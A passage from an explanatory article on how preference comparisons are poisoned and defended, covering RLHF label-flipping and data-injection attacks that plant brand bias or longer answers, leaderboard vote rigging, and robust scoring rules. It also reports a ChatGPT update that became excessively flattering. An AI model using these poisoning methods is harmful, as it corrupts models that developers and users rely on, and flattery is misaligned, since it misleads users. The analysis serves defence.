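| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

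A success rate of 50% means the lowest-ranked item has risen to the middle of the ranking. The chatbot result is far more extreme. That experiment used a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is around 90 labels. Wu and colleagues explain that the data set has a limited range of prompts and responses, with many identical responses in different comparisons. The attacker can therefore reverse many judgements about texts that closely match the target. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, but ran the other tasks five times each.

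The distortion carried over to a language model trained on the poisoned reward. Without an attack, the trained model picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. Reversing 1% of the labels raised this to 93%, and reversing 5% raised it to 99%. In all the tasks, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons fell only slightly, so a developer who checked only average accuracy could easily miss the problem.

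A subtler attack aimed to make answers longer. Companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text, so longer answers cost customers more. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the safety labels in a data set of 330,000 comparisons, again with LLaMA-7B. RankPoison, their method for choosing which labels to reverse, favoured those whose reversal would lengthen the model's answers with little damage to its safety training.

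| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 63.1 | – | 7.41% |
| Random reversals | 73.5 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% |

The "random" reversals came only from comparisons in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. Choosing carefully among these comparisons more than doubled the increase in length and caused less harm than choosing at random. The share of harmful answers still rose by a third, although Wang and colleagues describe the model's safety as well preserved.

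The poisoned reward model scored the longer of two answers higher 50.17% of the time, up from 41.52%. It had lost the original data's bias towards short answers but had not gained a clear bias towards long ones. Even this modest change in the reward made the language model's answers 36% longer. Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional attack. When they reversed labels only on questions beginning with "How", 70.15% of answers to such questions became longer, compared with 54.37% of answers to other prompts.

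#### Adding comparisons to a public data set

Many developers save money by training on public preference data, so an attacker may be able to add comparisons without becoming an annotator. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs whose preferred response mentioned a chosen company, group or organisation positively or negatively. They tested six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with both sentiments and two data sets, for 24 combinations. The attacker could not control how the developer used the data.

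Researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a data set of 349,000 drawn from Reddit (1%), and 2,000 to a set of 44,000 about helpful answers (4.6%). On average, the poisoned reward models scored the attacker's responses above the originally preferred ones in 88% to 90% of comparisons. Poisoning explains only part of this preference on the Reddit data. A language model wrote the attacker's responses, and a reward model trained without the poisoned pairs still scored them above the original Reddit replies 65% of the time. The equivalent figure for the helpful-answers data was 22%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% after poisoning.

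The language model then went through three rounds of training. In each round it wrote 32 responses to every prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest. This can quickly amplify a small bias. If 5% of a model's responses mention the target and the reward model always scores them highest, the chance that the top-scoring response to a prompt mentions the target is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Training on these responses makes mentions much more common in the next round.

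The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations, where success meant that mentions with the intended sentiment became more frequent and appeared for at least 10% of prompts. In ten of the twelve positive combinations, such mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five combinations they stayed at 3% or less. An attack that adds a mention of a soft drink to almost every answer would be easy to notice after release, but one that affected only relevant questions might go unnoticed for longer. Baumgärtner and colleagues left that version for later research.

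The developer in the experiments used the poisoned data twice, to train the reward model and to teach the language model how to answer. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's responses, it rarely chose one that mentioned the target until most of them did. This suggests that using separate data for the two stages would weaken the attack. However, the researchers did not test this defence through a full training run, and it won't help if the same attacker can poison both data sets.

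The reward model in this experiment had 3 billion parameters and the language model had 11 billion. Fu and colleagues later compared more than 20 language models in *PoisonBench* (2025) and found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoned preferences. The earlier results therefore can't be dismissed just because the models were small, but this finding doesn't show how well a company's private data checks would work.

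### How many false comparisons an attack needs

The experiments give percentages for particular data sets, so for a general answer, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler learner. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, and it is trained with a squared penalty on the weights. The attacker knows everything about the learner and can create a pair of responses with any desired difference in features.

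Suppose the attacker supplies the whole data set and wants the learner to end up with weights $\omega$. The attacker repeats one comparison $n$ times, and under these weights the preferred response leads by a margin $m$. Balancing the pull of the copies against the penalty gives

$$n\,\frac{m}{1 + e^{m}} = \lambda\,\|\omega\|^2$$

where $\|\omega\|$ is the length of the weight vector. The fraction on the left is never larger than 0.278, which it reaches at a margin of 1.28. At a larger margin, the learner already expects the result, so each copy pulls weakly. At a smaller margin, each copy pulls strongly, but the responses differ too little for the pull to move the weights far. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lambda\|\omega\|^2/0.278$ copies. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\|\omega\| = 5$, that is 90.

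When the data set already contains honest comparisons, the attacker also has to outweigh them. In Nika and colleagues' theorems, the number of added pairs sufficient for success grows with the size of the existing data set, but this upper bound doesn't rule out success with fewer. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of existing comparisons, so it may be uninformative for a large data set. They also find that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to training with a reward model, as the attacker's goal moves further from the original model, but this finding depends on the same lower bound.

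*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a more useful lower bound for reversed labels. It studies DPO, simplifying the language model to a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a label then shifts the slope of the loss by $\beta$ times the difference in features between the two responses, whatever the model's current weights, much as a reversed vote on a leaderboard always has the same total pull.

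Let $g$ be the slope of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants, which measures how strongly the honest data and the penalty pull the model away from them. Each reversal can cancel at most $2\beta$ of this pull, so the attack needs at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

reversals. An added comparison can't pull harder than $2\beta$ either, so the same limit applies to additions. The honest part of $g$ is a sum over all the comparisons. If a data set becomes ten times as large but keeps the same mix, the attacker needs about ten times as many false comparisons, as on a leaderboard.

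Only honest comparisons that bear on the attacker's target add to the resistance, which may explain why 0.3% of the labels were enough in some experiments. If honest annotators have rarely judged answers that mention a certain brand, they have provided little data to counteract false judgements about it. A million more comparisons about programming would reduce the attacker's percentage of the labels without making the attack harder. So the number of honest comparisons related to a likely target is a better guide to risk than the size of the whole data set.

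Repetitive data also help the attacker. The combined effect of 100 reversals is 100 times that of one if they all shift the slope in the same direction, but only 10 times if the directions are completely unrelated. Yang and colleagues use this relationship to prove that some attacks are impossible with a given number of reversals. The relationship also fits the explanation for the chatbot result above, in which many of the comparisons involved nearly the same text.

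Finding the smallest effective set of reversals is computationally hard in general, so the paper presents two approximate search methods. In a test on 50 comparisons from the Reddit data set, both methods recovered all seven planted reversals. On a measure of the difference in response probabilities, the resulting model was 0.224 from the clean model but only about 0.012 from the attacker's goal. The largest test on real data used 401 comparisons and ten reversals. The searches efficiently find a solution that is known to exist, but seven reversals were 14% of the smaller data set, so the tests provide little evidence about what share of comparisons an attacker would need to reverse to manipulate a full-sized model.

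### Feedback from a single user

Chatbot users who can't edit the training set may still influence it if the company trains on their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers up or down. After further training on this feedback, models became more likely to give the user's preferred answers to other people, whose prompts contained nothing malicious. The researchers used this method to insert false facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news into models.

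The ratings worked because the user could influence the answers as well as judge them. A chatbot user can keep prompting the model until it produces an answer they want to reward, then repeat the process, whereas a dishonest voter on Arena has to wait for a useful pair of models. Whether this would succeed against a commercial service depends on how many ratings the company uses from each person and how it filters them.

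None of these studies reports a real attack on a deployed model, and there appears to be no well-documented public case of one. But honest feedback has also caused trouble. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its view, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Many users liked agreeable answers, so the ratings could contribute to the problem without any coordination.

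### Tournament scores as rewards for software agents

Developers can also use a small tournament to reward a model during training. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do this for agents that fix software bugs. An agent makes several attempts at the same bug, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes automatic tests and 0 if it fails. When every attempt fails, the rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from them, even if some attempts came much closer than others.

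Behavioral Self-Rewarding uses the agent's own model to compare attempts that had the same test result. The model judges which attempt made more useful progress and how strong the preference is. A regularised Bradley-Terry fit turns these judgements into scores, giving slight, clear and strong preferences weights of 1, 2 and 3, so one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. In the main experiments, the scores changed the rewards of failed attempts by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt could never receive a higher reward than one that passed.

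The method produced small gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of them, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. For Qwen3-32B after 270 steps, the rates were 35.5% and 34.4%, a difference smaller than the spread between the baseline's evaluation runs. All tested configurations improved, and random rewards of the same size did not reproduce the gains, which suggests the comparisons contained useful information.

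The training program decides which attempts to compare, which prevents the main ways of manipulating a public leaderboard: arranging extra comparisons against a weak rival, repeating wins and bringing in outside voters. The program also shows the judge the attempts in random order, because models often favour whichever comes first or last.

The limit on the reward gives less protection than it seems to, because the program rescales the scores within each group. If only two attempts fail and the judge slightly prefers one, standardising their scores gives 0.71 and −0.71, whatever the size of the fitted gap. The later steps turn these into the maximum rewards of 0.15 and −0.15. A slight preference therefore has the same effect as an overwhelming one.

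Some training methods also remove the limit. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for this kind of task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group failed, this division cancels the factor of 0.15, so the judge's opinions can affect training as strongly as real test results do in other groups. A related method that only subtracts the other attempts' average reward keeps the limit.

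Scheduling the comparisons can't correct a bias in the judge. The same model makes all the attempts and judges them, so any mistaken idea it has about good debugging may recur in every comparison. Wu, Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the judge a known correct fix, but the agent could still learn to take actions that look careful without bringing it closer to a solution. If training makes most of the agent's attempts alike, they can also change the ranking of the others, as copies of a model can on a leaderboard, even though every attempt follows the schedule.

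## Limiting and screening the judgements that come in

Unlike a training program, which can choose every comparison and supply the judge, a public leaderboard takes judgements from strangers. Its operator can either make false votes harder to cast or look for them afterwards and discard them. Both approaches also burden honest voters, who usually far outnumber the dishonest ones.

### One attack budget

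Suppose a model has 500 wins and 500 losses, and an attacker wants to raise its score by 20 Elo points. If we treat the other models as one opponent of fixed strength, the attacker needs 61 extra wins, because $173.7 \times \ln(561/500)$ is 20. If the site draws pairs evenly from 100 models, the target appears in 2% of battles, so the attacker must enter about 3,050 battles. With a limit of 50 battles per account, the attacker needs 61 accounts.

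The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Battles | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3,050 | 61 |
| Limit of 10 battles per account | 3,050 | 305 |
| Limit of 200 battles per account | 3,050 | 16 |
| Site shows the target three times as often | 1,017 | 21 |
| Target already has 10,000 comparisons | 30,500 | 610 |
| Attacker also votes against one rival | 1,500 | 30 |
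| Attacker chooses the pairs | 61 | 2 |

Random assignment of pairs gives the most protection, because an attacker must enter 50 battles for each useful vote. The protection is weakest for new models, which have few votes and appear more often. Arena lists a model once its rating is stable and it has at least 1,000 votes, so the model in the example has the fewest votes a listed model could have.

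In the row about a rival, the attacker wants to close a 20-point gap to one model with a similar record. About 30 extra wins for the target and 30 extra losses for the rival are enough, and 1,500 battles provide both. Voting on all pairs therefore halves the number of battles needed here, and can reduce it further when votes on other models also help.

Real targets can require many more battles. Moving Gemini from second place to first took 45,000 battles in the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. At 50 battles per account, that is 900 accounts, or about 0.2% of the users on record at the time.

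The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts and whether it resets. If it counts only votes, the attacker can skip the other 98% of battles without using up the limit, and needs just two accounts. If it resets every day, one account can finish the original attack in 61 days, or nine accounts can finish it in a week. A daily limit therefore gives the operator time to notice an attack, but does not prevent a slow one.

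### Accounts, bot checks and prompts

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the total cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of battles, $m$ is the most that one account can enter, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the cost of an account, the cost of each battle and the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target.

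A rate limit reduces $m$, so the attacker needs more accounts. Lowering the limit from 50 battles per account to 10 raises the number needed for the original attack from 61 to 305, but the extra accounts add no cost if accounts are free. An identity check without a rate limit is no better, because the attacker then needs only one account. The two controls work together. If the check made each account cost a hypothetical \$1, the same change in the limit would raise the cost of the accounts from \$61 to \$305.

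#### Identity checks

A site can require users to log in with an account linked to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Most honest users already have one of these, so logging in costs them little money. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. If some visitors stop asking about private or embarrassing subjects, requiring a login will skew the prompts.

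Requiring work from each new judge also makes identities harder to acquire. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which AI models answer questions and rank each other's answers. A new model has to complete test tasks and put its reputation at risk before it can join the ranking. The developers claim that this makes running many identities unattractive. The tests keep out incompetent judges, but a competent attacker can pass them and then vote dishonestly. The method is also harder to apply to human voters on an open leaderboard, where many questions have no correct answer to test them against.

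#### Rate limits

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the rate limit on honest users' activity, such as their median number of votes. The average user in their data had cast 3.5 votes, so a median limit might be as low as three. That would raise the number of accounts in the example to 1,017, but it would stop many honest users from voting as much as they wanted, and the most enthusiastic voters would lose nearly all their influence. A limit of 50 would affect far fewer people.

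#### Bot checks

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Attackers can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs, so the puzzles add a small cost to every action. If each puzzle took ten seconds, an attacker entering 3,050 battles would spend about 8.5 hours solving them, while honest users casting 1.67 million votes would spend about 4,600 hours. Showing puzzles only to suspicious accounts would shift more of the burden to attackers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that Arena's bot checks failed to stop a small automated test in October 2024.

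#### Repeated prompts

An attacker who recognises the target from its answers to known prompts has to prepare for each prompt in advance. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing for 200 prompts costs at most about \$440, or \$2.20 per prompt. If the site ignored votes on prompts it had seen before, the attacker would need a new prompt for every battle. Preparing for the 3,050 battles would then cost up to \$6,700, and for the 45,000 Gemini battles up to \$99,000.

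This is the most expensive control in their analysis, but it relies on the attacker having to prepare for every new prompt. A company promoting its own model could avoid this preparation by recognising the model's answers from its records or a hidden watermark. Honest users also ask the same popular questions, so a strict rule would discard some of their votes. Giving repeated prompts less weight, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues also suggest, would lose less information.

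### Limits on pairs and skipped battles

Repeated votes by one account on the same pair are rare when a site assigns pairs at random. With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, and someone who enters 50 battles has about a 22% chance of seeing any pair twice. A limit of one vote per pair would discard very few honest votes. It would hardly affect the attacker either, who could still vote once on the target against each of its 99 possible opponents. The limit is more useful where people can choose what to compare. Arena avoids the problem by excluding votes from its public ranking when the user chose the models.

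A limit on skipped battles seems more promising, because the attacker in the example votes in only one battle out of 50. But some honest visitors also leave without voting, because they only wanted an answer or could not decide. If the site requires votes in most battles, these visitors may choose at random and add noise to the scores.

The attacker can meet such a requirement by voting honestly, or by following the public ranking, whenever the target is absent. These votes may be useful to the site, but they also make the account look normal, since only one of its 50 votes is false. Counting skipped battles towards the account's limit is safer, because it gives nobody a reason to vote carelessly.

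### Limiting how fast a score can rise

Chess organisers have a related problem with matches, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. In the earlier Elo example, two friends who staged 100 games could raise one player's rating by 308 points. US Chess, the American federation, has long limited such gains. Under its rules, a single match can change a player's rating by at most 50 points, and all of a player's matches together can change it by at most 100 points in 180 days and 200 points in three years.

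The friends can play as many games as they like without exceeding those limits. A player who is really improving can still gain points in tournaments, where opponents vary and the limits do not apply.

A leaderboard could limit how many points a model gains each week. An attacker could not get around this limit by opening more accounts, so the operator would not have to identify voters. But the limit would also delay honest corrections to a score that started too low, and an attacker could still reach the same rank by waiting.

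### Comparing a voter with earlier voters

If 90% of earlier voters preferred model A to model B, one vote for B is little reason for suspicion, but a voter who repeatedly votes against such large majorities is more suspicious. Chiang and colleagues built a test on this idea and applied it to IP addresses, the network addresses people vote from. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing answers based on scientific literature, uses the same test.

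For each new vote, let $n$ be the number of earlier votes on the same pair, and let $k$ be the number of those that favoured the second model at least as much as the new vote does. The test calculates

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

A new vote's p-value is the probability of a vote at least as extreme if the new voter resembles the earlier ones. If 99 of 999 earlier voters chose the second model, another vote for it has a p-value of 0.1.

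After $j$ votes, the test combines the evidence into

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

If p-values from ordinary voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $M_j$ follows the chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom. The test flags a voter whose $M_j$ is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It checks at five random points in the first 100 votes, so that nobody can behave well just before a check. Each check allows a false-alarm rate of $\alpha/5$, which keeps the overall rate at about $\alpha$ or less. With $\alpha = 0.1$, four straight votes with a p-value of 0.1 give $M_4 = 18.4$, just above the threshold of 18.2.

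#### Detection and false alarms

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and, for comparison, on 25 apparently normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes.

| Setting | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 21 of 25 (84%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

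Chiang and colleagues report a 90% true positive rate for the method. That figure seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous, which was 13 of 14 at the stricter setting. The method flagged only 52% of the anomalous users.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common anomalous users are. Half of the users in this test were anomalous. If only 100 of 10,000 were, the stricter setting would catch about 52 of them and also flag about 396 normal users. The looser setting would catch about 84 and flag more than 3,100 normal users. These estimates are rough because the test included only 25 normal users, so the true false-alarm rate at the stricter setting could be between 0.1% and 20%.

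#### Blind spots in the formula

The published test is much better at detecting votes for the weaker model than at detecting favouritism between evenly matched models. The threshold rises by about 2 with each vote, but a vote between evenly matched models adds only $-2\ln 0.5$, or 1.39, to the test statistic. A voter who always chose the same model against equal opponents would therefore never reach the threshold. To reach it in the long run, a voter has to keep making choices that fewer than about 37% of earlier voters made.

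The formula is also one-sided, so it can flag unusual votes only when they favour the second model. It records a vote for the second model as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. Every earlier vote is at least 0, so a vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1, however unusual it is. Running the test in both directions would fix this.

The test is also weak for new models, because the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A model with 1,000 votes spread over 99 opponents has about ten votes per pair, so even a choice nobody had made before would have a p-value of about 0.09. The test therefore has the least evidence when a new model is easiest to promote.

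The eight false alarms at the looser setting are surprising, because under the formula an ordinary voter adds at most 0.74 per vote on average, far below the rise in the threshold. Chiang and colleagues may have tested a different version from the one they published, or the normal users may have been less typical than their prompts suggested.

Chiang and colleagues call the method a first step. They also tried more rigorous tests that allow for dependence between the p-values, but these detected too little.

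### Attackers who copy the public ranking

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a different test that calculates how likely a voter's sequence of choices would be if the voter were honest. It then simulates many honest voters and flags anyone whose sequence is less likely than 99% of the simulated ones. The test caught attackers who always voted for the target model and chose at random between other models. Attackers who followed the public ranking on the other pairs evaded it easily.

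Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores that users see. An attacker who follows the altered ranking when voting then makes mistakes that an honest voter would not. The site can check whether each voter's choices fit the true scores or the altered scores better. More noise made attackers easier to detect but moved more models to the wrong rank.

That is a serious drawback for a leaderboard, whose main purpose is to publish an accurate ranking. The method also conflicts with openness, because anyone with the full set of votes can calculate the unaltered scores. In an earlier version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. It now promises only a fraction of the data, but says that anyone can use it to audit the leaderboard.

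### Small groups and partly honest voters

A test designed to look for favouritism can catch what the first test misses. If the target is equal to its opponents, an honest voter chooses it half the time, while an attacker always does. Each vote for the target therefore doubles the odds that the voter is an attacker. After 14 such votes in a row, the odds are 16,384 times what they were at the start, which is convincing even if the site has to check every model in this way.

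An account would need about 700 battles to see the target 14 times. With a limit of 50 battles, it sees the target about once, and one vote is too little evidence for any test. The rate limit forces the attacker to use more accounts, but it also leaves less evidence in each one. Voters who are honest some of the time are hard to detect for the same reason. Most of the users that Chiang and colleagues' test missed had behaved abnormally only some of the time.

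The operator therefore has to look for groups of accounts. The 61 accounts in the example cast 61 votes, all for the target, which would practically never happen by chance. The target's full record is much less suspicious, because 561 wins in 1,061 comparisons is only 1.9 standard errors above half. Shared networks, similar prompts or joining dates may show which accounts belong together. An IP address is a poor guide by itself, because a whole university may share one and a single attacker may use many.

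An attacker who votes on all pairs leaves more evidence. Always voting for the weaker model when the target is absent produces repeated upsets, which a test for unusual choices can catch within a few votes. The attacker can vote less aggressively, but then loses some of the advantage of using every battle. Screening and random assignment therefore work better together than either does alone.

Even so, Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker rich enough to hire many real people to vote. They measure defences by how many false votes an account can cast before the site detects it, a more realistic standard than complete prevention.

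### Careless voters and unusual tastes

Careless voters usually do not favour any model, but they still distort the scores by shrinking the gaps between models. Suppose 10% of votes are random clicks. A model that careful voters prefer to its opponent 75% of the time then wins 72.5% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 191 Elo points to 168. A model that careful voters prefer 99% of the time wins 94% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 798 points to 481. If carelessness is equally common on every pair, the order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between the best and worst models shrink most.

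Chiang and colleagues found differences in this direction when they asked graduate students to re-judge a sample of Arena battles. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts online.

| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Win rate, Arena users | Win rate, first expert | Win rate, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

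Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Experts who have been told to check facts may also disagree with ordinary users because they care more about accuracy.

The experts agreed with each other in only 79% to 90% of cases, and with users in 73% to 83%. Experts often disagreed with each other because a question had no single correct answer, so disagreeing with an expert once is weak evidence that a user was careless. Checking the 3,050 battles in the example would take about 200 hours at four minutes each, so expert review is practical for a random sample or a few suspicious accounts, but not for every vote.

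Statistical screening can also penalise people with unusual tastes. Someone who sincerely prefers short, blunt answers may often choose models that most voters rank low. If the site deletes such votes, the remaining voters will appear to agree more, and the leaderboard will represent minority tastes less well. An extra bot check or a human review is a better response to a flag than automatic deletion. Meaningless prompts, such as garbled text, are stronger grounds for removing a vote because they do not depend on which model the voter preferred.

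### The controls Arena describes

Arena's public documents give more detail on how it controls pairs and models than on how it controls voters. According to the Arena FAQ, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, and the site draws new models after every vote. The FAQ mentions no limit on votes.

Arena describes in its policy of 30 April 2026 how it samples and reweights pairs, how many votes a model needs and when a score is preliminary. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between two such models. The policy does not mention login requirements, bot checks, limits on accounts or tests for unusual voters.

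Older documents describe more of these controls. According to the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena's defences already included Cloudflare's bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. Arena also removed votes when an answer revealed the model's name. The superseded policy listed Sybil attacks, in which one person uses many identities, as a security concern and promised further statistical methods and optional logins.

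Arena may still use all of these controls, and has good reason to keep exact thresholds secret. But an optional login does little to raise the cost of an attack if anonymous votes still count. Outsiders cannot calculate what an attack on Arena would cost in 2026 without knowing whether those votes count and how many battles one person can enter. Arena could publish how many votes it removes and the share that comes from verified accounts without revealing how its tests work.

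## Scoring rules that limit the influence of any one source

Suppose 100 judges each compare items A and B ten times, choosing each item five times. One more judge then adds 10,000 wins for A. In a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, A now has 10,500 wins and 500 losses, so this one judge has raised A's lead from 0 to $173.7 \times \ln 21$, or 529 Elo points.

Screening might catch this judge, but some scoring rules limit the damage even if it doesn't. The last column of the table shows how many such judges, each adding 10,000 wins, it would take to give A a lead of at least 50 points. This number is a simple version of the breakdown function in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023), which gives the smallest attack that changes a result by a chosen amount.

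| Rule | A's lead after one such judge | Judges needed for a 50-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 529 | 1 |
| No judge counts for more than 50 comparisons | 17 | 4 |
| Mean of the judges' own scores | 13 | 4 |
| Every judge has the same total weight | 3 | 17 |
| Trimmed mean of the judges' own scores, dropping the top and bottom 10% | 0 | 15 |
| Median of the judges' own scores | 0 | 101 |

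For the rules that use the judges' own scores, the program first fits a separate lead for each judge, with a squared penalty of $\lambda = 1$. This gives the new judge a lead of about 1,360 points. Without the penalty, both that lead and the mean would be infinite.

The median does so well partly because all the honest judges agree exactly. If they had chosen by tossing coins, about 25 of the 100 would have split 5–5, with about 38 leaning each way. Then 25 dishonest judges would be enough to make the median jump past the ties to 58 points, the score of a judge who split 6–4.

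A median needs a score from each judge for each item. The average Arena user has cast fewer than ten votes, and even ten comparisons can place at most 11 models on a common scale. A leaderboard with more than 100 models therefore can't take a median across voters, but it can cap each voter's weight.

Caps are safer than equal weights where accounts are easy to create, because a cap never increases the weight of a small account. Equal weighting gives an account with one vote as much influence as a judge with ten comparisons, so 17 new accounts with one vote each would move A by 51 points, compared with 6 in the pooled fit.

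### How hard a distant judge can pull

These rules differ in how strongly each judge pulls on the combined score. Minimising the squared distance to the judges' scores gives the mean, and each judge's pull grows with distance from the combined score. Minimising the absolute distance gives the median, and every judge pulls equally hard. The Huber loss combines the two, so the pull grows with distance up to a threshold and stays constant beyond it.

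Some loss functions level off, so a judge whose score is far enough from the others has no influence. In the example, the new judge's score is 7.8 Bradley-Terry units from everyone else's. The new judge's influence is proportional to 7.8 under squared loss, 1 under absolute loss and 0 under a loss that has levelled off.

Ignoring judges whose scores are far from the combined score has two drawbacks. Those judges may be sincere, and the combined score may have several stable values. If half the judges score an item at −3 and half at 3, the program can settle near either group's score, and a few false judges can determine which.

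Under the log-loss, each comparison contributes at most 1 to the gradient with respect to an item's score, but a judge who submits 10,000 comparisons can contribute up to 10,000. A scoring rule therefore has to limit each judge's total contribution.

### Tournesol's two stages

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which should be seen by more people. Its scoring program, Solidago, first turns each volunteer's comparisons into a separate set of scores, then combines the sets with a rule that limits each volunteer's influence. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11, so there is little data on either.

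#### Scores for one judge

The first stage uses a method from Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. It allows graded judgements as well as wins and losses. On Tournesol, a judge moves a slider between −10 and 10, and the program divides the result by 10 to get $r_{ab}$, which is positive if the judge prefers $a$. It then finds the scores $\theta$ that minimise

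$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_a \theta_a^2 + \sum_{(a,b)} \left[\Phi(\theta_a - \theta_b) - r_{ab}(\theta_a - \theta_b)\right]$$

The first term is a squared penalty. In the second, the slope of $\Phi$ is the judgement that the current scores predict. Tournesol uses $\Phi(t) = \ln(\sinh t / t)$. The sum has one entry per pair, so a judge can't gain influence by repeating a comparison. The 10,000 wins in the opening example would count as one judgement.

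Fageot and colleagues prove that making a recorded judgement more favourable to a video always raises its score. But adding a new judgement that only slightly favours a video will lower its score if the video was expected to win clearly.

They also prove that changing, adding or removing one comparison moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most

$$4\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}\, \sigma^2$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the strongest possible judgement. The guarantee needs both the penalty and the limited slider. In a related model that accepts judgements of any size, one absurd entry can move the scores as far as a judge likes.

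Tournesol sets $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 50$, which gives a limit of 283 units. This is far too loose to offer much protection, since a judge whose only comparison is at the end of the slider puts the two videos just 10 units apart, which moves the list by a distance of about 7. Most of Tournesol's protection against a dishonest judge therefore has to come from the second stage.

#### Combining judges when an item has few

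An ordinary median gives no protection to a video that only one person has judged, because it equals that person's score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, solve this by adding a pull towards zero. Their quadratically regularised median is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is judge $n$'s score for the item. Each judge pulls with a force of at most 1, and the first term resists with a force of $z/L$. A single judge can therefore move the result by at most $L$, however extreme the score, and $F$ judges can move it by at most $FL$. Allouah and colleagues call this property Lipschitz resilience.

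The same limit also means that more honest judges are needed before the combined score matches their view. Suppose $L = 0.1$ and everyone who has watched a video scores it at 2. With five judges the combined score is 0.5, and it takes 20 judges to reach 2.

Everyone's scores are also harder to put on one scale when some people judge few items. If one judge has compared only excellent videos and another only bad ones, a score of zero means something different for each. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, adjusts each judge's scale using the items that other judges have also scored. It combines these adjustments using a clipped mean, which moves any value outside a window around the regularised median to the nearest edge of that window. The window widens as more judges take part, so with enough of them the result is the ordinary mean.

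Their theorem says that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if every two judges have enough items in common to compare their scales, and each item has more than

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

judges. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, this comes to 1,280 judges per item when $L = 0.1$. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the formula shows how quickly the requirement grows when some items are close together.

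Allouah and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores from 150 judges on 300 items. Setting $L = 0.1$ reduced accuracy only slightly when every judge was honest, and improved it greatly when some judges submitted random scores for every item. When the data were very sparse, a simpler method that rescaled each judge's scores to the same range and took medians did better, because too few judges had scored the same items.

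#### Tournesol's version

Solidago sets the common scale using the 100 most active users among those it trusts enough. This works with sparse data and saves computing time, but gives heavy contributors a special role. To combine the scores, it minimises

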